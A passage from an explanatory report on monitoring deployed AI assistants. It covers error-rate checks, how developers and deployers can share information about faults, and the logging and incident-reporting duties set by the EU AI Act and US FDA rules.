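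The fifth clause would save the most time. It replaces a decision about each request with a decision about who may read what, and the privacy officer can still see every use of the permission. But it exposes some customers' messages to reviewers even in months when nothing is wrong, so it should cover few people and conversations.

The threshold in the seventh clause balances unnecessary rewrites against missed disagreements. If the teams' true disagreement rate is 5% of replies, they will rewrite the definition unnecessarily about one month in 25. If it is 20%, the monthly check will reveal the problem about 95% of the time. Smaller differences can go unnoticed for a while, but they do less damage to the comparison.

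The tenth clause gives both teams a shared goal, but they could meet half of it dishonestly. The evaluation team could close the gap by adding hard questions until the test score fell to 82.5%. Comparing each category separately makes this kind of manipulation harder, and counting the days to a repair rewards improving the assistant as well as the test.

### When the developer and the deployer are separate organisations

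The two teams may also work for different organisations, since many companies build their products on another organisation's model, as most of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees did. The developer then knows when the model or its servers change, while the deployer knows its own policies and customers. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* adds that responsibility is even harder to establish when automated judges also take part in decisions.

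Some faults are almost impossible for the deployer to detect. Suppose the support company's provider sends 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, the share in Anthropic's case before the load-balancing change, and that this raises the error rate on those requests by 30 percentage points (an invented figure). The assistant gives 240 more wrong answers a day, but its overall error rate rises by only 0.24 points, which the company has no realistic chance of noticing with 100 labels a day. The provider could find the fault by counting misrouted requests in its own logs.

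The developer can't see other faults, including the cancellation policy. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work pointing out that developers don't know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors use and passes the information on. Deployers have several reasons not to share it. Activity logs may contain personal data that the deployer can't legally share without consent, promises to business customers may forbid sharing them, and a company gains little by disclosing its own failures.

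The two organisations can still exchange a good deal of information without sharing conversations. The deployer can send error counts by category and model version, along with test questions that its staff have rewritten to remove personal details. The developer can give notice of model changes, keep the old version available long enough to run both versions on the same test, and publish known faults with their start and end dates. The deployer should ask for these commitments in its contract, since a large developer has little reason to arrange them for one customer after the contract is signed.

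### What the law requires of each

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets logging and monitoring duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An assistant that answers refund questions would not normally count as high-risk. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must build the system to record relevant events automatically, and must run a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner for deaths.

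The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system in operation. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell the provider immediately about any serious incident. Both organisations must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, subject to other laws such as those on data protection. A company that deletes its records after 30 days would therefore have to establish which of them count as logs. A company that takes ten days to approve access to conversations would use up most of the 15-day reporting period before anyone read them, although the Act allows an incomplete first report.

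As adopted, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A company needs to check the amended text before planning around either pair of dates.

In the United States, reporting duties for medical AI come mainly from the general rules on medical devices. A manufacturer must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. The limit is five working days in some urgent cases. A hospital has ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. These rules depend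 on someone noticing an event, but a model that slowly becomes less accurate may harm patients without any single case that a doctor would trace back to it.

The rules also affect how quickly a manufacturer can repair such a model, because a significant change to a device normally needs a new FDA review. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes and how the company will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan could cover retraining on data from recent patients and set a fixed test that the new version has to pass. If a hospital finds a decline in performance and the repair falls outside the plan, it can stop using the model at once but may wait months for a repaired version.
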